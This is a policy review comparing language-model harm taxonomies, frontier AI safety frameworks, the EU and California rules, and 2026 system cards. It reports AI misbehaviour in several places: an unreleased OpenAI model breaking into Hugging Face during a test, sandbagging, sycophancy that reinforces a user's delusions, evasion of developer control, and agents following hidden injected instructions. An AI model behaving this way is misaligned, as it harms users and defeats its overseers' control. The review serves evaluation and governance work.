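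Ten of the risks fit clearly into one earlier category of harm, seven fall into more than one, and four don't fit well into any. The seven overlap mostly because the risks are sorted by mechanism, and one mechanism can cause several kinds of loss. This causes little trouble in practice, because a team can list the same risk under two headings.

The four that do not fit easily into the older categories are more serious. In most of these cases the loss depends on what a person does with the model's output. Weidinger and colleagues imagine a man who asks about his quarrels with his wife and receives invented research in favour of "physical escalation". The person hurt is his wife, who may never have used the model. A fraud victim's loss resembles Shelby and colleagues' "economic loss", except that a thief took the money instead of a system withholding it. Malicious code could destroy a family's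 photographs or shut down a hospital. In each case the older categories can describe some of the damage afterwards, but a tester relying on them would not have known to look for it.

Where a taxonomy places harm to creative work depends on its basis for sorting. Weidinger and colleagues look at the market in which artists work, and put their passage on creative work in their sixth area, among broad effects on the economy. Shelby and colleagues quote the same passage under allocative harm, as an example of economic loss, because they look at the artist who earns less.

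### Two overlapping lines of work

Shelby and colleagues began the literature search for their five categories in February 2022, two months after the first version of Weidinger and colleagues' language model taxonomy came out, so the five categories are not the older scheme. Several of Shelby's co-authors worked at Google Research, a sister organisation of DeepMind. Both teams drew on the distinction between allocation and representation, which dates from 2017, and much of the research that Shelby and colleagues reviewed also predates the two schemes.

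The two teams wrote for different readers. Shelby and colleagues say that a taxonomy built around one type of model is highly useful to people who work on that model, but less useful to people who build a search engine or a social network, where several models run at once and much depends on how people use the product. Later researchers borrowed from both lines of work. Slattery and colleagues, for instance, started from the 2022 version to work out the subject headings of the AI Risk Repository.

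### From lists of harms to tests

*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022), another DeepMind paper, tried to help people who design benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to score models. It kept representational and allocative harm and added "capability fairness", which a model achieves when it performs equally well for different groups, or when any difference is justified. Benchmarks seldom measure what happens to people after a model generates text. Gaps in performance are easier to measure, and Rauh and colleagues expected them to lead to harm later.

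They compared 17 benchmarks. Nine measured only representation, six measured only capability and one measured both. The remaining benchmark tested truthfulness, to which neither label applies. None directly measured the allocation of resources or opportunities, so the benchmarks continued the neglect of allocative harm that Blodgett and colleagues had found in earlier research.

Capability fairness overlaps with quality-of-service harm, but it also covers text about a group. Weidinger and colleagues had already distinguished between the language a group uses and language about that group, using Kurdish and American history as an example. If a model performs poorly on Kurdish history, anyone who asks about it gets poor answers, Kurdish or not. The word "capability" can be confusing because frontier developers use it for potentially dangerous abilities, while Rauh and colleagues were concerned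 with abilities that some people don't benefit from.

Rauh and colleagues also separated harm in a single output from harm that appears only across many outputs, as in the image search for "CEO". They asked benchmark designers to say whether the harm falls on the people a text describes, its readers, its apparent author or society at large. Their example of harm to society is a language model used for weapons research, although their paper is mainly about offensive text.

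Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues returned to the problem in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), which proposes three layers of evaluation. The first examines a model's capabilities and outputs, the second how people interact with it, and the third its effects on wider systems such as the economy. Tests of outputs alone can find only hazards, so for false medical claims, researchers would measure not only how often the model makes them but also whether patients believe them and whether public trust in medical information declines.

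*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman et al., 2023) divides its categories of social impact into two groups. Seven apply to the base system, before anyone has chosen a use for it, and include bias, unequal performance, privacy, environmental impact and the labour of content moderators. Another five concern people and society, and include the concentration of authority and effects on work and creativity.

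Researchers often leave out the broader effects when they build a test. *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), a dataset for checking the safeguards of language models, kept the first five areas of the 2021 taxonomy and dropped the sixth. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings shown to chatbot users, left out unequal access, lost jobs and environmental harm because researchers generally cannot detect them in a single conversation. It divided the errors that do appear in a transcript into finer categories, such as overconfidence and misrepresented abilities. These decisions are sensible for each project, but if every project makes them, nobody tests for the sixth area.

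*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) calls the taxonomies of Weidinger and Shelby invaluable for mapping harms but too broad for assessing a particular use. For example, false information may be a high risk when somebody asks about politics but a low one when they are writing a story.

In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its generative AI profile, AI 600-1, as voluntary guidance. The profile takes a different approach, putting 12 risks in a single alphabetical list. One is easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which had no heading in the 2021 taxonomy. Others include environmental impacts and harmful bias. But the list mixes different kinds of entries. The weapons entry concerns information or a capability, privacy is something people lose, and the "value chain" entry concerns components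 from other suppliers. The list does not include loss of control over a model.

### Sorting by stage of life

In *LLM Harms*, Chen, Atkinson and colleagues (2025) arrange harms by stage in a model's life under five headings: harms before deployment, harms from direct output, misuse, societal and systemic harms, and harms in downstream applications such as medicine or education. They screened 1,986 records from January 2021 to June 2025, kept 200 and interviewed ten experts.

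Chen and colleagues' main change is to include the working conditions of data annotators and the environmental effects of training in their first stage. Weidinger and colleagues covered only the operation of language models and referred readers elsewhere for both topics. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 450,000 people label data and rate prompts, at a median of $2.10 an hour, and reports of symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress among people who label hateful or graphic text. These workers suffer harm before the public can use the model, and testing the finished model would not reveal it.

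Chen and colleagues put the emissions from fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters (training it further for a new task) at about 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. This figure looks far too high and needs checking. Fine-tuning normally takes a small fraction of the computing power of the original training, and Weidinger and colleagues report an estimate of 552 tonnes for the whole training of GPT-3, a model more than twice as large.

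The stages also don't form a strict sequence. Misuse, societal effects and professional use all happen while a model is in service, and none has to come before the others. Biased training data falls in the first stage and biased text in the second, although the data produces the text. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework that uses the same five stages, describes them as "interdependent rather than sequential". Like Suresh and Guttag's seven sources of harm, the stages are most useful for working out who could have intervened, and when.

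Sorting by stage added few of the risks that the 2021 taxonomy had postponed. Chen and colleagues have 15 sub-headings under their five stages, including "security and privacy attacks", but none mentions weapons or a model that acts without human direction.

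## How do developers and laws choose the risks that frontier models are tested for?

Developers of frontier models choose much of what they test for by working backwards from a severe outcome, such as a pandemic or the collapse of a power grid. They trace a route by which a model could cause it, then test for the ability that the route requires. Weidinger and colleagues, by contrast, mostly listed harms that researchers had already seen or expected soon, and set aside those that depended on capabilities several years away.

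*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) set out the newer approach. The team included people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have all since published their own frameworks. The paper described two kinds of test. A dangerous capability evaluation measures whether a model could, for example, attack a computer network or manipulate people. An alignment evaluation measures the model's tendency to use such abilities for harm. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to use both when deciding how to train, release and secure a model.

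METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published one. Most of the thresholds in these policies concern capability, or what a model can do. The policies address propensity, or what a model tends to do, less often. One example is OpenAI's plan to study "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse on a test than it would in real use.

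### From a severe outcome to a threshold

In version 3.0 of its framework, as quoted by METR, Google DeepMind analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. It then defines each "Critical Capability Level" as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of those paths.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies these steps to cyberattacks. The severe outcome is a catastrophe caused by hacking military or industrial systems. To cause it, an attacker needs "zero-day" exploits for many well-protected systems. These exploits take advantage of flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. OpenAI therefore sets one of its highest thresholds at a model that can find such flaws and write working exploits for them without human help.

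Nobody can test models directly on real power stations, so OpenAI relies on proxies. Every covered model takes a set of automated tests, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. It can then order a "deep dive", such as an assessment by outside experts. The testers try to match what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so they use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best software tools available. They treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

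OpenAI uses two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must then have the safeguards in place during development.

In Guide 51's terms, a model that crosses a threshold is a hazard. Crossing it is only weak evidence of how likely anyone is to suffer harm, which also depends on who gets access and what defences exist. But testing for thresholds lets a developer act before anyone is harmed, which a register of past incidents cannot do. The method only finds harms that depend on a new ability, so it misses harms like GPT-3.5-turbo rejecting more Black-named applicants than White-named ones, which required no new ability.

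The method also depends on developers measuring a model's abilities correctly. During a test in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model, and its chief scientist explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI now requires monitoring when it trains any of its most capable models with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost.

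### The frameworks in force

The table lists the main risk categories at five developers. METR's comparison dates from December 2025, and the Google DeepMind row includes a change from April 2026.

| Developer | Version | Risk categories |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN); cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research combined with misalignment |
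| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 (2025; since replaced) | CBRN weapons; autonomous AI research and development; cyber operations |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, as METR listed it in December 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, as METR listed it in December 2025 | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |

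All five companies list cyberattacks and biological weapons. They differ more over what a model might do by itself. Meta's list has no category for this, xAI's has a general one for loss of control, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's focus on models that speed up AI research. METR found that biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research were the most common concerns across all twelve policies.

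OpenAI's framework has stayed in use longer than the company expected. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, the most demanding level. In August 2026, it announced that it was rewriting the framework after concluding that a model called Astra might have reached that level for cyber capability. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold and still cited the existing framework.

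Google DeepMind has revised its policy three times since May 2024. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, the latest revision merged the category for misalignment (when a model's aims differ from its developer's) with the one for machine learning research. Version 3.1 also introduces "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain domains, alongside the critical capability levels, according to a note that Google DeepMind (2025) added to its announcement of the previous version.

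Anthropic has changed the structure of its policy the most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version matched levels of capability with required protections, called AI Safety Levels, and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the protections in place in time. Anthropic dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has main chapters on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with the notes on AI Safety Levels in an appendix.

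None of the five lists includes discrimination, but two of the other policies do. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, covers outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, and the chip maker NVIDIA covers unlawful discrimination "at-scale". Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison contain capability thresholds, but Cohere's and NVIDIA's do not. With so few policies this could be chance, but bias doesn't seem to increase with capability, so it has no obvious place in a policy organised around capability.

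### Five criteria and two cases

OpenAI publishes the criteria a risk must meet to become a "Tracked Category", which it tests for at every covered release. It adapted these criteria in part from Meta's framework. They depend on OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

The table applies the criteria to the hiring case and to an attack in which a small group uses a model to shut down hospitals and electricity across a region. The verdicts are judgements that OpenAI has not published.

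| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Hiring discrimination | Large cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal route from the capability to severe harm | Only to lost jobs and income | Yes |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Yes, with matched applications | Partly, with simulated targets |
| Severe | A believable scenario that reaches the definition of severe harm | No | Yes |
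| Net new | An outcome that people could not achieve with the tools of 2021, at that scale, by that actor or for that cost | Mostly no | Yes, if it once took a far larger team |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly remedy it | No | Yes |

The severity criterion excludes the hiring case. The first criterion arguably does too, since it also requires a route to severe harm. Gao and colleagues' matched applications come closer to the actual harm than most cyber tests can, so difficulty of measurement isn't the reason for the exclusion.

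By a rough calculation, the case falls far short of $200 billion in damage. If each lost interview cost the applicant a job worth $50,000, which is a generous assumption because most interviews don't lead to a job, it would take four million lost interviews to reach that total. At GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 percentage points, this would require nearly 190 million applications from Black applicants. Even then, the economy as a whole might lose much less, because in most cases somebody else would get the job and the wages. The main thing wrong with discrimination is who bears the damage, and a measure of total economic damage takes little account of that.

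A lower threshold would still exclude the hiring case, because human recruiters and older screening software discriminated long before 2021, so the harm is not new. OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if its scale is new, and the harm might count as new on that basis if a single model screened applicants for thousands of employers and repeated the same error at all of them. But the harm would build up over months, and employers and courts could correct at least part of it.

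OpenAI judges a category of risk by its worst plausible case. Most cyberattacks, such as one that leads a single hospital to pay a ransom, fall far short of its definition of severe harm. An attack that caused a regional shutdown would meet it, so OpenAI tests models for the skills involved, which are also useful in smaller attacks. Discrimination has no comparable extreme case, so this approach does not lead to tests for its common and moderate forms.

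OpenAI's other decisions show that it doesn't track a risk just because it is severe. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories to its "Research Categories", which it studies without setting thresholds, even though a nuclear explosion would be about as severe as any outcome on the tracked list. One reason is that much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so nobody can study the threat fully outside a classified setting, and a developer has trouble testing how much its model increases the risk. Another is the physical barriers to building a weapon, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material.

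The criteria also leave plenty of room for judgement. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could have severe, "hard-to-predict" consequences. That may be a good reason for caution, but the route to thousands of deaths is much less definite than it is for cyberattacks. If OpenAI read "plausible" as strictly for self-improvement as the hiring case would require, the category might not meet the criteria.

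### What the laws count

The European Union's AI Act uses a broader idea of harm. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, turns those five interests into five types of risk. Its examples include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage and the concentration of power.

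The Code then sorts the sources of risk under three headings:

- **Capabilities** are what a model can do, such as attack networks, plan over long periods or automate AI research.
- **Propensities** are a model's tendencies. The Code lists discriminatory bias here, along with making things up, breaking the law and resisting changes to its goals.
- **Affordances** are features of a model's situation, such as the tools it can use, how its developer releases it, how many people use it and how closely they supervise it.

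This scheme separates several things that most lists mix. The hiring case appears both as a type of risk, under fundamental rights, and as a source of risk, under propensities. The scheme also includes a model's number of users, which matters for a harm that grows with each use.

Every signatory must assess four specified risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, using the five types as a guide, so a company could in principle add discrimination, which is not one of the four. But a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Small models discriminate too, so a developer's lawyer could reasonably argue that the harm is not specific to the most capable models.

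OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026, to meet EU and California requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own approach. The newer document uses the EU's four risk categories. One of them, harmful manipulation, corresponds to a category that OpenAI had removed from its own framework a year earlier, although the company has not yet set any tiers for it. The law therefore widened OpenAI's list, but only to include the risks it names, and OpenAI did not add a fifth category based on the Code's broader types.

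In the clause that METR quotes, the Code also requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do. They may add propensities or estimates of risk to these definitions. A company that treated discriminatory bias as a systemic risk would therefore have to describe it in tiers of capability, which suit hacking better.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, is narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things:

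- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

California's thresholds are far below OpenAI's own. OpenAI's "thousands" of deaths is at least 40 times California's figure, and its "hundreds of billions" of dollars is at least 200 times California's. OpenAI's governance framework summarizes the California test slightly more narrowly than the statute does, mentioning deaths but not serious injuries.

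The hiring case still falls outside the law under the lower thresholds. On the same generous assumptions as before, lost wages would reach $1 billion after fewer than a million applications, which a popular screening product could plausibly handle. But lost wages are not obviously damage to property, the rejections are not a single incident, and the law's list of what the model must have done doesn't include ranking applicants. The cyberattack doesn't fit easily either. If a criminal group directs the model throughout, the attack has human oversight, and California's wording covers only attacks that lack it. OpenAI's definition of cyber risk includes models that help human attackers, so in this respect the company's list is broader than the law.

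The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 concerned "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Before signing the bill, the governor negotiated amendments that brought its definitions close to California's, so New York's test is likely to exclude the same harms as California's. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

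Both states also leave much of the detail to developers. SB 53, in the passage METR quotes, requires a large developer to publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. The company decides which test scores would indicate that a model could cause a catastrophe as the statute defines it.

### Harms that accumulate

Criteria based on severity and single incidents exclude harms that are small for each person but large in total. Suppose people have a billion conversations a year with chatbots about their health, and one in ten million leads to an avoidable death. These invented figures would give 100 deaths a year, twice California's threshold, without any incident that a regulator could investigate. The same reasoning applies to slow damage to public trust or to illustrators' pay, and to much else that Shelby and colleagues call societal harm.

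A defender of the frameworks could answer that their scope is deliberately narrow and that other rules cover the harms they leave out. OpenAI says that its wider safety work addresses many harms below its severity threshold, and that a high threshold ensures the worst risks get enough attention. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes itself as a complement to Google's other responsibility practices. Discrimination law and the EU's rules for high-risk uses apply to hiring software whether or not a frontier framework mentions it.

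There is also a practical argument for the division. Halting a release makes sense if a model could help someone start an epidemic, because nobody can undo an epidemic. It makes less sense for a biased ranking that a developer can detect in use and correct with an update. Similarly, OpenAI handles influence campaigns outside its thresholds because it thinks monitoring a product after release works better against them than testing a model beforehand.

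Leaving other harms to other policies and laws is more convincing as a source of remedies than of information. For each tracked category, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for deciding to release the model, though it may redact or summarise them. Its framework contains no equivalent commitment for other harms. Discrimination law mostly works after an applicant has been turned down for a job, and the applicant has to suspect the software before there can be a case. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* found little reporting on social impacts, so this approach has not so far produced much evidence that anyone can check.

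Frameworks could remedy this without treating every harm as a catastrophe. A developer could halt a release over the gravest risks and still publish regular measurements of the slower ones. The EU Code's list of sources already contains most of the headings needed for those measurements.

### Who decides what goes on the list

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the account of how each tracked risk could lead to severe harm. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The group can choose to ask independent experts for an opinion.

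OpenAI justifies some of its choices better than others. It explains at some length why nuclear weapons are hard to study. For persuasion, it states that the risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but doesn't specify which of the five criteria they fail. It adds that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, which might mean that they are too gradual, too hard to measure, or not OpenAI's to solve. Because outsiders can't tell which of these reasons led OpenAI to exclude persuasion, they don't know what evidence would reverse the decision.

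Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key areas of risk. He also warned readers not to rely on the company's own list of changes, which he considered incomplete, and noted that several of his criticisms applied to other companies too. The outside review of Google DeepMind's framework judged the 2026 version an improvement overall, but found its new section on governance thin. The reviewers thought the framework still relied on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. Anthropic's current policy has rules for choosing external reviewers of its risk reports and for what their reviews must contain. This gives outsiders a formal role, though reviewing a report on risks already chosen is a narrower task than reviewing the choice of risks.

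The similarity between a dozen developers' lists is weak evidence that they haven't all missed the same thing, because the developers did not work independently. OpenAI acknowledges that it drew on Meta's framework for its criteria and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. GovAI adds that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules, which partly explains why developers' categories sometimes match the law's.

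## Which harms in system cards fit the older categories, and how fully are they reported?

Severe risks take up only part of a system card. Developers also test how a model responds to a user who mentions suicide, or whether it stereotypes a group, and researchers had names for many of these harms before language models became popular. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, both published in September, show the range. The table groups the main tests by subject and lists where they appear in each card. An "agent" here is a model that acts through software tools, for example by sending email or making purchases.

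| Subject | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Preparedness (chapter 10): biological and chemical | Responsible Scaling Policy: chemical and biological |
| Cyberattacks | Preparedness | Cyber evaluations |
| Automated AI research | Preparedness: AI self-improvement | Responsible Scaling Policy: AI research and development |
| Harmful requests | Model Safety (chapter 4): difficult conversations, violence, images, agents' actions | Safeguards and harmlessness: illegal substances, surveillance, influence operations, biological weapons |
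| Attempts to defeat safeguards | Robustness (chapter 5): prompts designed to get past refusals, instructions hidden in material an agent reads | Agentic safety: hidden instructions; also tested for cyber safeguards |
| Young people | Model Safety: six areas for users under 18 | Safeguards and harmlessness: child safety |
| Distress | Model Safety: self-harm; Health (chapter 6): mental health, emotional reliance, self-harm | Safeguards and harmlessness: mental health |
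| Accuracy and elections | Health: medical answers; Hallucinations (chapter 7): factual errors | Safeguards and harmlessness: election integrity |
| Bias | Hate, as a category in the image tests | Safeguards and harmlessness: bias, political even-handedness |
| The model's own conduct | Alignment (chapter 8); Monitorability (chapter 9) | Responsible Scaling Policy: alignment risks |

Chapters 4 to 9 of OpenAI's system card have no section on bias or unequal performance. The Health chapter gives Astra a score of 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a test of how well models help clinicians, up from 60.5 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The chapter doesn't compare scores by patients' language, sex or race, so readers can't tell whether the improvement applies to all these groups. Anthropic tests for bias directly, and used similar headings earlier in the year for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The subjects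 in the table don't include hiring, lending or welfare benefits, so allocative harm remains neglected, as it was in language research in 2020.

On privacy, Weidinger and colleagues worried about chatbots reciting addresses from their training data. OpenAI now places agents in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software, and measures how often they disclose data they shouldn't. Astra did so in 4.3% of these tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 14.1%. When OpenAI added a policy telling the agent when to ask the user for approval, Sol's rate fell to 8.8%, while Astra's stayed about the same at 4.5%. The policy evidently reduces careless disclosures, which Astra had already mostly stopped making, but does little to prevent other disclosures.

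Most of the scores measure compliance with OpenAI's rules. For difficult conversations, the main measure is the share in which the model's responses and actions are not "disallowed according to our safety policies". OpenAI chose conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Hard conversations are useful for comparing models, since all the models would score nearly perfectly on easy ones. But risk in Guide 51's sense includes the probability of harm, which these scores don't measure.

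OpenAI does estimate more realistic rates for some kinds of misconduct. It simulated 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks and flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 of them. The chapters on distress and young users contain no comparable estimate of how often Astra mishandles a conversation with, for example, a suicidal teenager.

### Applying the three-part test

The next table shows whether an older category names the loss, who bears it, and how the system causes it. It covers tests outside the severe-risk chapters, including tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The placements are judgements, and neither company has published similar ones.

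| Harm tested | Nearest older category | Loss | Bearer | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | Representational | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Political one-sidedness | Representational, loosely | Partly | Partly: a party is not a social group in the usual sense | Yes |
| Hateful content | Representational | Yes | Yes | Partly: a user may have asked for it |
| Sexual exploitation of children | Interpersonal (technology-facilitated violence) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
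| Self-harm and eating disorders | Interpersonal (health) | Yes | Yes | Partly: the danger can build up over a conversation |
| Emotional reliance | Interpersonal (agency) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data disclosed by an agent | Interpersonal (privacy) | Yes | Partly: the data may belong to a company | Yes |
| Tracking and surveillance | Interpersonal (privacy); societal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Election interference | Societal (political and civic) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
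| Instructions for crime or violence | Depends on what the user does | No | No | No |
| Sycophancy towards a distressed user | Interpersonal (health, agency) | Yes | Yes | No |

Five of the 11 harms pass all three parts. Four of the other six are difficult at least partly because of their cause. A tester could learn from the older categories that people can lose their health or their standing, but would get less help in choosing which conversation to simulate.

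Instructions for crime don't fit the older categories in any respect, because developers test how a model responds to a request, without identifying a victim. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 gave a slightly lower share of harmless replies to single requests than Opus 5, mostly because of requests about illegal substances. The person harmed could be the user, a customer or nobody. The malicious use category in the 2021 taxonomy had the same problem, as does any test of what a model agrees to write.

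### Sorting by forbidden content

AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, sorts harms by the type of content a model should not produce. Version 1.0 has 12 hazard categories in three groups:

- **Physical hazards:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons, which include chemical and biological ones.
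- **Non-physical hazards:** intellectual property violations, defamation, non-violent crimes, hate, and privacy violations.
- **Contextual hazards:** sexual content, and specialised advice on subjects such as health, law, finance and elections.

MLCommons sends a chatbot thousands of prompts, and evaluator models judge whether each reply breaks the rules for its category. The chatbot's grade depends on how its share of violations compares with that of reference systems. The categories are practical because a judge needs only the prompt, the reply and a rule, and doesn't have to find out who the user was or what happened next. Calling them "hazards" is also reasonable under Guide 51, because a reply containing instructions for a weapon is a potential source of harm.

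This way of sorting groups very different losses together. A defamatory sentence damages someone's reputation as soon as another person believes it, while instructions for a nerve agent cause injury only if someone follows them. The benchmark can test both in the same way, which is probably why a list of content can cover the older categories and the severe risks more easily than a list of losses can.

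Harm is harder to find with such a benchmark when the answer looks acceptable. If a hiring model rejects a qualified applicant because of their name, its answer doesn't break a rule about hate or crime. An evaluator can find the discrimination only by changing the name and comparing many answers, as Gao and colleagues did. OpenAI's tests of difficult conversations also judge responses against policies, so they are likely to miss the same kind of harm. However, the company's separate tests for young or distressed users take more account of who is asking.

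### A chatbot that agrees with a false belief

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are sending him messages through the television. He hasn't slept for three days and asks whether he is right to stop answering the door. The chatbot replies that he has noticed things other people miss and that protecting his privacy is sensible. Over the next two weeks he stops seeing his family and misses an appointment with his psychiatrist.

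The man's health deteriorates, his relationships suffer, and he has less control over his own life. These losses are familiar, and Shelby and colleagues would class them all as interpersonal harm, which the man himself clearly bears. But the examples they give are of systems that show people something upsetting, give an abuser a tool, or infer a private fact. Here the system goes along with a belief he already held, and each reply makes it easier for him to confess more.

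The 2021 taxonomy comes closer but doesn't quite describe the case either. Its misinformation category covers people who come to believe a false claim that a model generated, but this man believed the claim before he opened the chatbot. Nobody intended to harm him, so it isn't malicious use. Overreliance on a human-like system is the nearest category, but it omits the model's tendency to agree, since a person can also rely heavily on a chatbot that disagrees with him when he needs it to. Developers can strengthen that tendency by accident when they train a model on people's ratings of its answers, because people often prefer agreement.

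Anthropic treats that tendency as a flaw in the model's character. Its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.5 covered sycophancy alongside the ability to sabotage work and awareness of being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 4.6 improves agentic performance and model safety* (2026), automated audits of the next model found low rates of sycophancy, "reinforcement of user delusions", deception and cooperation with misuse, all classed as misaligned behaviour.

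OpenAI starts with the user's situation. For its Health chapter, it has long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which an artificial user pushes the model towards a bad reply. The alignment chapter separately describes training Astra to respond to signs of mental health problems. This suggests that even a single card can cover the harm in two places, and both are useful. Testing for sycophancy can reveal a tendency that also makes business advice worse, while testing conversations with distressed users shows whether that tendency appears where it could do the most damage.

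OpenAI scores these conversations by the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. This is better than judging only the last reply, which could miss an earlier mistake. But a conversation gets a perfect score if each message is acceptable on its own, even if the messages together encourage a delusion. In the television example, most of the replies could pass as sympathy. OpenAI has also tested Astra with a safeguard that combines warning signs across conversations. This partly addresses the problem, but the safeguard detects danger and doesn't measure how the user fares.

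The remedy may also be outside the model. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had got worse in some responses to users talking about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the instructions it gives the model in its own app, claude.ai. Another company that builds a product on the same model writes its own instructions, so its users would not automatically get the improvement. Tests for this harm therefore need to be run on products, but system cards are mostly about models.

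### Persuasion as an ability

Both of the older taxonomies describe the losses manipulation causes, such as money lost to fraud or a voter's lost trust in what they read. But developers and regulators increasingly treat manipulation as a model capability, like writing an exploit.

Persuasion isn't necessarily harmful, though. Someone who gives to charity after talking to a chatbot may have heard a good argument and be glad they gave. To show manipulation, researchers would need to know whether the system lied, exploited a weakness, or got people to do something they later regretted. A persuasion score measures a potentially harmful ability that both a health campaign and a swindler could use, just as both defenders and attackers can use the ability to find security flaws.

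Anthropic tests separately whether a model will help with influence operations and how well it can run one. In the first set of tests, simulated users seek the model's help over several messages, and Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5. In the second, a model plans and runs a simulated covert campaign, and Anthropic scores how effective it is. Anthropic ran this test on a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training, so that refusals would not hide its ability. That version was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. A low score on the first test is a reason to train the model to refuse more often, and those refusals matter more if the model scores high on the second.

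The companies and the EU disagree about whether manipulation belongs among the severe risks:

| Body | Where manipulation goes |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outside the Preparedness Framework since April 2025; listed in its 2026 framework for legal compliance, but without tiers |
| Google DeepMind | A critical capability level, for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings |
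| EU Code of Practice | One of four risks that every signatory must assess, with emphasis on large populations and powerful decision-makers |

OpenAI's Preparedness chapter for Astra therefore rates only biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The company's preference for monitoring influence campaigns after release has some merit, because a campaign depends on accounts and audiences that a laboratory test can't reproduce well. Still, persuasion could plausibly meet at least one of OpenAI's criteria, that a tracked risk be "net new", because a single system can hold separate conversations with a great many people at once. It is much less clear whether the damage could meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

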